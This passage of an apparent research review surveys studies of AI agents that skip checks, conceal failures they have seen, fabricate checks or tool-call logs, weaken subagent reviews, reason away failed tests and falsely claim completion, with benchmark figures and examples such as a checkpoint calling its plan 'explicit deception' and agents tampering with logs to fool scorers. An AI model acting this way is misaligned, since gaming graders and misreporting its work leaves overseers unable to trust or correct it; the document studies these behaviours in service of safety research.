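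A developer would need a different fix for each explanation. If graders rewarded false claims, the graders need better evidence. If the work agents claimed never differed from the work they did in the training tasks, the developer needs tasks long enough for an agent to claim work it hasn't done, and a grader that can detect when this happens.

The benchmark's rates also don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They used large, nested collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The benchmark has only five tasks, though each model repeated them.

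The benchmark provides little evidence about whether agents skip checks to avoid what they might find. A permission fault in a company's payments service doesn't reflect badly on the agent that finds it, so the agent has no obvious reason to avoid finding one. Saving effort is a simpler explanation for leaving a file unread.

### Charging for a look, and making it count

SAFE, Tafveez's experiment on deployment decisions, comes closer to separating the two motives. Models choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. They gain 100 points for a successful launch and lose 150 for a failed one. The main part of the study combined five fields, such as healthcare and cybersecurity, with different probabilities of a problem, levels of severity, penalties for inspecting and ways of presenting the evidence. Each model faced each of the resulting 900 scenarios five times.

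When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. Much of the skipping looks sensible, because o3 and Sonnet 4.6 inspected more often when past problems had been more serious. o3 inspected 15% of the time when those problems had been documentation errors that affected nobody, and 89% of the time when they had involved serious bias against a protected group. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 51% to 98% under the same conditions.

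A 60-point charge made every model inspect less, while a duty to fix any problem found deterred mainly o3. But adding the duty to the charge made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more. GPT-5.5 inspected 33% of the time with the charge alone, 47% with the duty added, and 55% when the duty came with a threat of cancellation. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 72%, 92% and 96%. If the models were avoiding inspection so as not to have to act on what they found, these rates should have fallen. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may have made inspection seem like a required part of the procedure.

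Tafveez also took cases where models had skipped the inspection, changed one feature of each and ran them again. Removing the charge led the models to inspect in 91% to 100% of these cases. Removing the duty changed the decision in none of GPT-5.5's 23 cases, 8% of Sonnet 4.6's 25 and 64% of o3's 25. The study had no eligible cases for Opus 4.8. Tafveez chose cases in which the change could matter, so the percentages show that these features can drive a decision but don't measure how often they do.

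For three of the four models, then, the cost of inspecting explains the skipped checks much better than evidence avoidance does. The exception is o3, the oldest of the four, which inspected only 40% of the time when inspection was free but a bad finding could cancel the project. That behaviour fits this report's definition of evidence avoidance well, since the definition includes skipping a check because of the loss a finding would cause. Tafveez nevertheless counts the result against strategic ignorance, because the threat to the payoff deterred o3 more than the duty did.

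The models' behaviour after inspecting makes the other three results more informative. When a finding called for halting the launch, o3 halted 88% of the time, GPT-5.5 93.8%, and the two Claude models every time. A model that halts the launch over a bad finding has something to lose by inspecting, much like an agent that admits every failed test. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 nevertheless always inspected when it was free, even under the threat of cancellation, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. However, an undiscovered problem could lose them 150 points, which gave them a reason to inspect that a completion-based reward wouldn't.

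### How far to trust stated points and stated reasons

The points in SAFE existed only in the prompt, and losing 60 of them had no other consequence for the model. It may have treated the deduction as a real loss, or as part of a role it had been asked to play. The deduction was also large, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much economizing matters in ordinary work.

The models' explanations are even weaker evidence. Tafveez's classifier found no strategic ignorance among the reasons for skipping checks. Two people who independently coded a sample agreed with the classifier more than 92% of the time, so the result isn't simply a labelling error. But the classifier used that label only if the model presented not knowing as useful in itself, for instance because a discovery would make it responsible for a delay, so a model had to state an embarrassing motive openly to be counted.

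The explanations also omitted factors that affected the decisions. In one set of cases, Tafveez replaced vague background records with a named report that might exist. This changed between 48% and 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but the models mentioned it in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. Conversely, when Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase at least 92% of the time but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The models' behavior when inspection was free is therefore much better evidence about avoidance than the reasons they gave.

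### Tests that are sure to pass

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research concerns agents testing what they had built, which is closer to the payments example than SAFE, where the models were inspecting someone else's system. He tentatively guessed that the agents avoided end-to-end tests because failed tests had coincided with poor reward in training.

He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very hard, long, unsupervised tasks. The agents did end-to-end testing poorly even when he explicitly asked for it. He thought they were most reluctant when a test might fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. This fits the earlier payoff comparison, in which false alarms lower an honest agent's reward. But human programmers also dislike unreliable tests, because someone has to investigate each false alarm, so the agents' reluctance could also be a way of saving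 effort.

One of his examples shows how hard it is to tell the motives apart. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program work on other things while it waits. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones, and the agent did none of the testing it had planned. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. When he told the agent to remove the old versions, it did only part of the job and didn't say so.

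Greenblatt thought the agent had held back partly because the tests used the old functions. It might have been reluctant to edit tests, since training penalizes that as cheating. It might also have been reluctant to make tests fail, or to switch them to the new code, which would make it more obvious if that code didn't work. Only the last two reasons would be evidence avoidance, since developers deliberately teach agents to be cautious about editing tests.

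He also noticed that agents tended to leave out the parts of a task that they were most likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. He tentatively guessed that training had rewarded them for omitting parts that might fail visibly, and for not mentioning the omission. We would expect this if honest agents avoided checks where *p* is high. But those parts usually also take the most work, so the agents may have skipped them to save effort. Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before its context ran out, which he thought might reflect a penalty on length in training or the risk of being cut off. If so, it was limiting its output for one of those reasons.

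Some agents ran checks but weakened them. When Greenblatt's agents started subagents to review their work, they sometimes gave the subagents instructions that made the review much less critical. A developer who records only whether a review took place would miss this.

All of this is one experienced user's impression, without counts or a comparison group, and he says his use of the models is not typical. If his guess about failed tests is right, agents should run more end-to-end tests after training in which a failed test didn't lower their reward. Until someone tests this, his post is a good reason to look for evidence avoidance in coding agents, but it doesn't establish that it happens.

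### Acting before the evidence is in

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in a more controlled setting. Its agents had to decide whether to take actions such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing a refund, an agent should look up the charge and confirm that it is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. A program checked the log for whether the agent had obtained each piece of evidence before acting. The researchers tested five models, each in two different scaffolds.

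In tasks that called for a single action, agents acted before completing the required investigation in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. Agents that completed the investigation went on to act correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations.

The agents were also good at judging evidence that someone else had gathered. For three of the combinations, Lin and colleagues gave the agents all the evidence for 100 of these tasks and asked whether a proposed action was permitted. The agents answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in only 28% to 52% of the same tasks. Part of the gap comes from having to construct the action, but trouble interpreting results is not the only reason agents skip checks.

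In other tasks, the right course was to investigate and then take no action. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs of these tasks. These early stops are hard to explain as avoiding bad news, because an agent that ends without issuing a refund has no completed refund for further checks to call into question. Saving effort or carelessness would explain both the early stops and the early actions.

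Lin and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash on 43 of the single-action tasks with one decisive record made unavailable. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than before, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the missing record. The agents also called this tool more often when the record was missing. DeepSeek's average rose from 1.1 calls to 2.6.

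Most of these agents therefore seem to have looked, failed to get what they needed and gone ahead anyway. This differs from skipping the check, because the agent attempted it, and from misreporting, because the agent never saw a failure. In the payments example, this would be like an agent starting the test suite, getting no result because the test server is down, and releasing the change anyway. However, the logs don't prove that each agent asked for the exact record or noticed that it was missing, since an agent might have called the right tool for something else.

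Showing the agents the relevant tool responses reduced the number of runs in which they acted from 66 to 45 out of 129, though the effect was statistically clear only for Qwen. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect on any of the three agents. Oddly, they acted least, in 22 runs, when the person making the request assured them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Lin and colleagues think the agents were responding to the conflict between the assurance and the missing record.

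The study scored the agents' actions, not their final reports, so it doesn't show whether they disclosed what they had failed to confirm. Its results suggest that developers who get agents to run a check also have to make sure the agents don't treat an empty result as a pass.

### Checks that agents report but never made

Fabricated checks have been a known problem since at least April 2025, when the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Smyth and colleagues cite it among the investigations confirming that AI systems claim actions they never took. The 409 false claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench show that the problem has continued since o3 and also affects other companies' models.

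Requiring an agent to confirm that it has done its checks doesn't always make it do them. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a checklist to complete before finishing, and used software that wouldn't let it stop until it confirmed in writing that it had gone through the whole list. Sometimes the agent wrote the confirmation without having gone through the list. He calls this "clearly a lie", although elsewhere in the post he says he hadn't seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way.

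An agent can also fabricate a check of a file that it did open. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in a corrected form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without one. The researchers' interpretation is that the model may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one it was given. A grader that only checked whether the file's contents appeared in the log would accept the claim.

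Developers now report these habits in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Anthropic admits to a slightly different fault in Opus 5, which can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. The main agent may believe what it reports, but it has not checked the work, though it could have opened the files or rerun the tests itself.

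In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, and OverclaimBench didn't include Mythos 5.1. Greenblatt had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably less trustworthy in his own work than he expected from their system cards, partly because he used them for unusual tasks.

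An agent may also fabricate the record of a check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 logs. Some agents expected the scorer to read their logs and experimented with ways to tamper with them. Faked logs can fool a grader that compares reports with logs, unless the software that runs the tools keeps a separate record that the agent can't edit.

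## Evidence that agents misreport failures they have seen

To measure how often agents conceal failures, researchers need runs in which an agent meets a failure and then has to report on its work. The easiest way to produce these is to break something the agent needs. For example, when a file reader returns an error, the error enters the agent's context, and a judge can check whether the agent reported it.

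### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks of this kind, 40 for each of five obstacles, drawn from fields such as medicine, law and economics. No instruction encouraged lying, and an agent could answer from memory or guess, as long as it said so. GPT-5 judged whether each final response disclosed the obstacle.

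| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool can open the attached file | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the information needed | Answering as if the file had been enough | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file won't open, but one with a similar name will | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
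| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The document to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the real one. They did so in 22% of runs when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the document didn't exist. The judge counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the file was a placeholder.

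GPT-5's rate was zero for the nonexistent documents because it consistently labelled its substitutes as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think this is probably due to measures against deception that OpenAI describes in the model's system card. But GPT-5 still concealed 62.5% of the broken file readers and 72.5% of the failed downloads when the tool was missing, so whatever measures OpenAI took did not carry over to fairly similar failures.

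An agent may not notice an error that appears in its context. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a short error message as a minor glitch and carry on. But they also describe logs in which the agent plainly registered the problem. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, printed "Dose found: None" and then reported a specific dose. The researchers picked ten logs to illustrate the behaviour, so these don't show how often agents noticed errors.

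The tasks also differ from the payments example, where an agent that sees the refund tests fail has learned that its work is wrong. An agent that can't open a file has learned that it lacks a source, but its answer may still be right. The download tasks match *m*, the rate of misreporting, more closely because the user asked for the step that the agent saw fail.

Some of the concealment seems to come from how users phrase their requests. Many of the reading tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to say that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed this demand for three of the models that concealed most, the concealment rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered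 the three models' rates on the reading tasks, from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

In their slides for ICML 2026, Guo and colleagues add a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With the tool available, the concealment rate fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. The large drop for the file reader suggests that many agents, at least among models from 2025, conceal failures only because they have nowhere to report them. Those agents need a different fix from agents that have learned that admitting failure earns no reward.

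### Neutral prompts and prompts that favour success

A high rate of concealment means less if the prompt pushed the agent towards it. To separate concealment under pressure from concealment without it, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of the 1,532 tasks in *DECEPEVAL*. The neutral version gives only routine requirements. The induced version has the same facts, files and tools but adds a reason to present the work as successful. For example, an editor might warn that a missed deadline means failure and possible replacement, or a department might want to preserve its original conclusion without reopening a review.

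The researchers made sure that the agent could get the evidence it needed to report honestly, and that it had an honest course of action available. A Claude Fable 5 judge decided whether the agent had misrepresented what it had seen. On a sample of 100 runs, the judge agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators 97% of the time.

Two of the three groups of tasks bear on reporting. In the tool-use tasks, agents report what their tools returned, including failures. In the long-horizon tasks, new facts arrive as the agent works, and it may have to correct something it said earlier. (The third group, coding, is mainly about exploiting tests.)

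| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, induced | Long-horizon, neutral | Long-horizon, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 45.5% | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% | 66.6% | 54.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
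| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% | 36.2% | 53.1% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.1% | 78.4% | 50.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |

The neutral columns are the better guide to ordinary use. Their rates average about 10% for tool use, far below those Guo and colleagues found. The models here are newer, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also state the relevant facts explicitly, so an agent is less likely to overlook a failure or to have no room in the answer format to report it.

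The induced columns show that a model with a low neutral rate can still misrepresent events often when given an inducement. Grok 4.5 did so in 3% of the neutral long-horizon tasks and in nearly all of the induced ones. In the tool-use tasks, the prospect of a gain raised the rate most for eight of the nine models, while pressure from threats or deadlines raised it least for seven. The gains were only described in the prompt, so the comparison measures how models respond to a described incentive and provides little evidence about what a real reward would teach them.

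Adding inducements to deceive sometimes reduced deception. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 only an incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of runs and openly refused in 24.2%. When they added pressure, conflicting goals and weak oversight, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals rose to 57%. Many of its responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that it had recognised the heavier prompts as attempts at manipulation. Ordinary work rarely involves such blatant manipulation, so the 58.7% deception rate may be more relevant to it.

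Comparing the table with Smyth and colleagues' file reviews suggests that a model can be candid about failures it is shown but poor at admitting what it never looked at. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest neutral rates in the table but was among the most misleading models in the file reviews. Claude Opus 5 was the least misleading in those reviews but misrepresented events in 58% of the neutral long-horizon tasks. OpenAI's rewards for admissions on impossible tasks may have taught GPT-5.6 Sol to admit failures it sees but not to admit what it skipped. The two benchmarks use different tasks, software and judges, though, so the contrast could have other causes.

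### What an end-state check leaves out

Many benchmarks judge an agent by the final state of a database or a set of files. This gives a reliable count of false claims, but the count combines cases where the agent didn't check its work with cases where it misreported what it found.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines published logs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for errands such as email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and a separate program tests whether the apps have changed as they should. Advani calls it *false success* when the agent writes "success" but the tests fail.

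Advani left out agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, along with runs that ended without any verdict. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent claimed success. The rate therefore describes agents that could declare failure, though the models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Suppose an agent that skips its check always claims success. Among runs where the work is flawed, the share reported as done is then

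false success rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

A rate of 75.8% could equally come from an agent that skips 75.8% of its checks and never conceals a failure, one that always checks and conceals 75.8% of the failures it finds, or one that skips half of its checks and conceals 52% of the failures it sees. The apps end up in the same state in every case, so only the log can distinguish these cases. It records whether an error or an unwanted result reached the agent before it wrote "success".

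Advani's account of the logs suggests that agents skipped checks rather than misreported failures they had seen. Agents that falsely claimed success in AppWorld tended to read information from the apps, change nothing, and then declare the task complete. They may have seen no error, but reading the apps could also have shown them that the task wasn't done, so the pattern is not conclusive.

Advani also studied 9,876 customer-service conversations with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 that failed, about 36% ended with the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't, such as processing a refund. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks independent verification may be a useful defence, though one such setting can't prove it. The customer's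 reply would both alert the agent to a failure and expose a false claim, so the low rate could mean that agents noticed more failures or that they misreported fewer of the ones they noticed.

Language models were poor at spotting false success, even when given the full task specification. None of Advani's combinations of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the work was complete, whether or not it was. A developer who used such a judge as a grader in training would unintentionally reward agents mostly for claiming completion.

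### What a model's activations show about belief

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues tested whether an agent's internal activity differs when its report is false, since a difference might show whether the agent believed the report. They ran three small open models on Guo and colleagues' obstacles and on similar tasks that the agents could complete. Of the 3,210 runs they collected, 940 ended in an unfaithful report.

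They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. For each run, it combined activations from the first step, the last few steps before the report and the report itself. Given one unfaithful and one faithful run, neither used in training, the probe scored the unfaithful one higher 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The best language-model judge did so 83% to 84% of the time. When the researchers applied the probe at each step, unfaithful runs already scored higher before the agent wrote its report.

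This shows that the activations contain information that predicts an unfaithful report. It is much less certain that this information is a belief that the report is false. Every unfaithful run came from a broken or restricted environment, while the faithful runs included many in which everything worked. A probe could therefore do fairly well just by detecting that a tool had failed or that the task was of a kind that usually goes wrong. Its scores fell when the researchers removed the activations from the first step, before the agent had met any obstacle, so it relies partly on the task itself. A better test would compare honest and false reports that followed the same failure.

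Bottman and Oblomkov's classifier still worked after the models had become much less honest, which is stronger evidence about what the models believed. But those models were judging short programs and logical arguments, not reporting on a long piece of their own work.

Xu, Song and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. Whenever its score passed a threshold, the software prompted the agent to review whether the evidence supported its progress and its report. Under a neutral prompt, unfaithful reports fell from 74% to 16% for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 19% for Gemma3-12B. Information about the failure was evidently still available to these agents, since a request to look back was usually enough to change the report. This fits Greenblatt's experience of agents that admitted incomplete work as soon as he asked. We can't tell from these results whether the agents were aware of the failure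 when they wrote the original report or only recognized it when asked.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers now test for this before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October safety update, has sections on tests called Blocker Deception and Broken Search Tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also includes Blocker Deception. According to OpenAI's summary of the November results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

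Because OpenAI calls the obstacles known, this is closer to misreporting than to failing to read a file. The newer release also did worse than the previous one, at a time when OpenAI was testing for the problem. The comparison doesn't establish that rewards for completion caused the decline, since the models differ in many other ways. In September, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). These cases confirm that the problem occurs, but we can't calculate how often without knowing how many runs they came from.

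Anthropic's findings are more mixed. Its card for Mythos 5.1 describes a fall in false claims of completion. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. That resembles an unsupported claim more than a concealed failure, because the model doubted its answer but had not seen it fail. The card for Opus 4.8 gives examples of the model falling short of a human researcher. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, these include both fabricating and skipping easy checks.

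### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These results all describe models after training. To connect misreporting with reward, researchers have to compare versions of a model from different points in training, as Højmark and colleagues did with OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

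The researchers change what a checkpoint believes about its grader and then observe how the checkpoint behaves. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. A language model turns this description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers train one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the grader and the leadership have swapped preferences. Both copies then attempt the same task. If they behave differently, the cause is their different beliefs about what the grader and the leadership want.

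The preferences are set out in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might not believe a line in the prompt, or might recognise it as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. The documents give the parties opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom the model was trying to please. The documents never show an AI model acting on these preferences, since the checkpoint might simply copy that behaviour.

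In the main honesty task, the agent must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool. It can then keep its promise or use the tool to complete a coding assignment. The early checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of runs under the first belief and 24% under the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke it in 87% and 9% of runs, a gap of 78 points.

The effect of beliefs about the grader clearly grew during training, but these results don't prove that training made the model more dishonest. The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, and the early checkpoint's original rate was also well above 40%. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents make both checkpoints think more about honesty in general.

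In one run, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, but that the grader would still run the tests. It called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. The researchers chose this example for its clarity.

The task doesn't measure *m*, because the agent breaks a promise about how it will work, and misreporting means giving a false account of a result. A second task comes closer, since the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. Again, the late checkpoint was much more sensitive than the early one to what it believed the grader rewarded. But the figures don't come from the agent checking its own work, and the agent can't choose not to look. The results therefore don't show which kind of dishonesty a completion-based reward would bring out first.

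### The same model before and after training

Liang and colleagues, whose measures of bullshit appeared earlier, made a more direct comparison by testing assistants before and after training on human approval. In their shopping tasks, a customer wants a product with a certain feature. When the assistant had no information about whether the product had the feature, the share of responses claiming it did rose from about a fifth before training to more than four-fifths afterwards. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, the share of false claims rose from about an eighth to about two-thirds.

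These two situations roughly correspond to an unchecked claim and a concealed failure. Both kinds of claim became much more common during the same training, and the unsupported kind was more common before and after. We would expect this order if the reward favours pleasing answers and the model starts out less willing to contradict its evidence than to go beyond it. However, the assistant had no check to run and so could not choose to skip one, which means the result does not show whether training discourages checking. The result also covers only single replies, not the long tasks that agents have to report on.

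In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The trained models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed the simple tests that the judges had written.

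The models in that study were weak by current standards, but their reward had the same flaw as a completion-based one. Wen and colleagues didn't have to assume the models knew their answers were wrong. A model that makes a more persuasive mistake may mislead its judge without misreporting anything it has seen.

### Whether any study has measured both habits during training

None of these studies tracks *s* and *m* through the same training run. Guo and colleagues measured concealment in finished models that could not avoid encountering the failure. Smyth and colleagues measured what finished models left unread. Højmark and colleagues had several checkpoints from one run, but no task with an optional check. The prediction that the more common habit grows faster, in the ratio *m*/*s*, has therefore never been tested directly on agents.

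Existing methods would be enough for such a test. A developer could save checkpoints throughout a training run with a completion-based reward and give each checkpoint the same set of tasks, with an optional test suite. The developer could then measure from the logs how often each checkpoint ran the suite before claiming success, which gives *s*.

Measuring *m* from those same logs would become harder as training went on, because an agent that rarely checks its work has few failures to conceal and could look honest for that reason alone. An agent that skips 99% of its checks and has a flaw in half of its work sees only five failed checks in 1,000 rollouts. If it concealed 2.4% of them, as in the earlier example, the developer would have to read the logs of about 8,000 rollouts to find one case.

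The developer would therefore also need a second set of runs in which the software always runs the suite and shows the agent the result. These runs would give a usable estimate of *m* at every checkpoint, whether or not the agent would have run the suite itself. But an agent may treat a result it is shown differently from one it gets by running the suite itself, so it would be worth comparing the two early in training, while the agent still runs enough checks of its own.

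These measurements would also show whether the two habits share parameters. If training changes each decision separately, an agent that has almost stopped seeing failures should hardly change how it reports them. If *m* kept rising in the second set of runs anyway, that would suggest the spillover described earlier.

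## Reasoning away a failed check

An agent that sees a failed test may find a reason why the failure doesn't count, rather than admit it or knowingly hide it. Suppose each refund test in the payments suite waits for the customer's balance to return to zero. A customer who paid 4.756 dinars gets back 4.76, so the balance never reaches zero and the test times out. The agent attributes the timeouts to a slow test server and reports that the rounding change is complete.

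Test servers are often slow, so the excuse is plausible. But the agent has evidence against it, because the refund tests in dollars and euros passed and only those in currencies without two decimal places timed out. It could also run the refund tests on the old code, which rounded charges and refunds the same way, and see them pass.

### Motivated reasoning, honest mistakes and cover stories

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, borrow the term *motivated reasoning* from psychology. A motivated reasoner starts with a desired outcome and works towards it, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down those against it. This differs from *unfaithful* reasoning, where a model's written chain of thought doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. An agent that persuades itself that the server is slow may leave a faithful record of biased reasoning.

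The earlier test for evidence avoidance also works here, because an honest mistake doesn't depend on what the agent gains from it. If the agent blames the server less often when admitting failure would earn as much as claiming completion, the prospect of losing reward is part of the reason for the excuse.

The changed reward would also make lies with a cover story rarer, so the developer needs another way to tell whether the agent believes its excuse. After the agent reports, an engineer could ask it where to look for the cause of the timeouts. An agent that believes its excuse will suggest the server, while one that is lying may suggest the refund code.

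| | Is the excuse rarer when an admission earns as much as a claim? | Does the agent rely on the excuse when it gains nothing from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | Yes |
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Lie with a cover story | Yes | No |

The comparisons are better for estimating rates than for judging single rollouts. As with evidence avoidance, they can miss habits from earlier training. The last two rows are also hard to tell apart if a model's beliefs vary with the context.

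Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, made the first kind of comparison. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggestion. If a model chose the hinted option only when it had the hint, they classed its reasoning as motivated. They then left out responses that mentioned the hint and trained probes on the models' activations. The probes could predict whether a model's reasoning would be motivated before the model had written any, with scores between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

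This suggests that a model sometimes leans towards an answer before it argues for it. An agent might likewise be inclined to report success before it thinks of the slow server. But a model that follows an expert's suggestion may be reasoning sensibly, because the suggestion is some evidence about the right answer, whereas a reward for claiming completion is no evidence about why a test failed.

### How often agents explain failures away

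Coding agents often dismiss failed tests. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents could write and run tests but never saw the results of the hidden tests that scored their work. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had already existed. It had run the same test on its starting code to confirm this in only 23 of the 321.

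Many of the dismissals may have been correct. The new feature passed its hidden tests in 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failed test, compared with 52.7% of those that ended on a passed one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were almost equal, at 68.1% and 68.6%. The agents' own tests predicted the hidden results so poorly that ignoring a failure was not obviously a mistake. Still, an agent that says a failure existed before its changes, without looking at the old code, is making an unsupported claim.

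These figures don't establish a motive, because Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't vary the reward. Running a test on the old code takes effort, so an agent might skip it even if it had nothing to gain from either result. Their labels also don't distinguish an agent that told the user about the failed test from one that left it out. If the agent in the payments example reported that the refund tests had timed out and that it suspected the server, an engineer could judge that explanation.

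Some agents admit failure. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) classifies how agents ended long coding tasks. In 26% of failed steps, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features. In 52%, it reported completion without naming any failing check or missing requirement. We can't infer from the 52% how often agents reasoned a failure away, because agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests had passed, and many of them had probably seen no failure to explain.

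An agent could learn to explain away failed checks from cases where the excuse was true. Suppose the refund tests time out whenever the work is flawed, and also in one in ten cases where it is sound, because the server is slow. On an easy task where only 5% of changes are flawed, the slow server causes about 66% of timeouts. An agent that ignores them is usually right, and even a correctness-based reward will tend to reinforce the excuse if the agent can't easily find out more. On a hard task where half of all changes are flawed, the slow server causes only 9% of timeouts, so an agent that carried the habit over from easy tasks would nearly always be wrong to ignore them.

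### Justifications that grow during training

Howe and Carroll observed motivated reasoning becoming more common as a model trained. They rewarded Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, for one kind of choice, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. They called these principles a constitution. There were three datasets:

- 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, where training rewarded compliance and the constitution stressed avoiding harm
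- 288 choices between a safe option and a risky one
- 299 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later

They trained one model in each direction on the last two datasets, for five settings in all. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the researchers used the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones as examples of what to prefer and avoid. They repeated this for ten rounds. The score depended on the answer and correct formatting, not on the quality of the reasoning.

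They then tested the models on 58 to 62 new questions per setting, with the opposing constitution in the prompt. Over the ten rounds, the models followed the constitution less in all five settings and wrote more justifications for ignoring it. One model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

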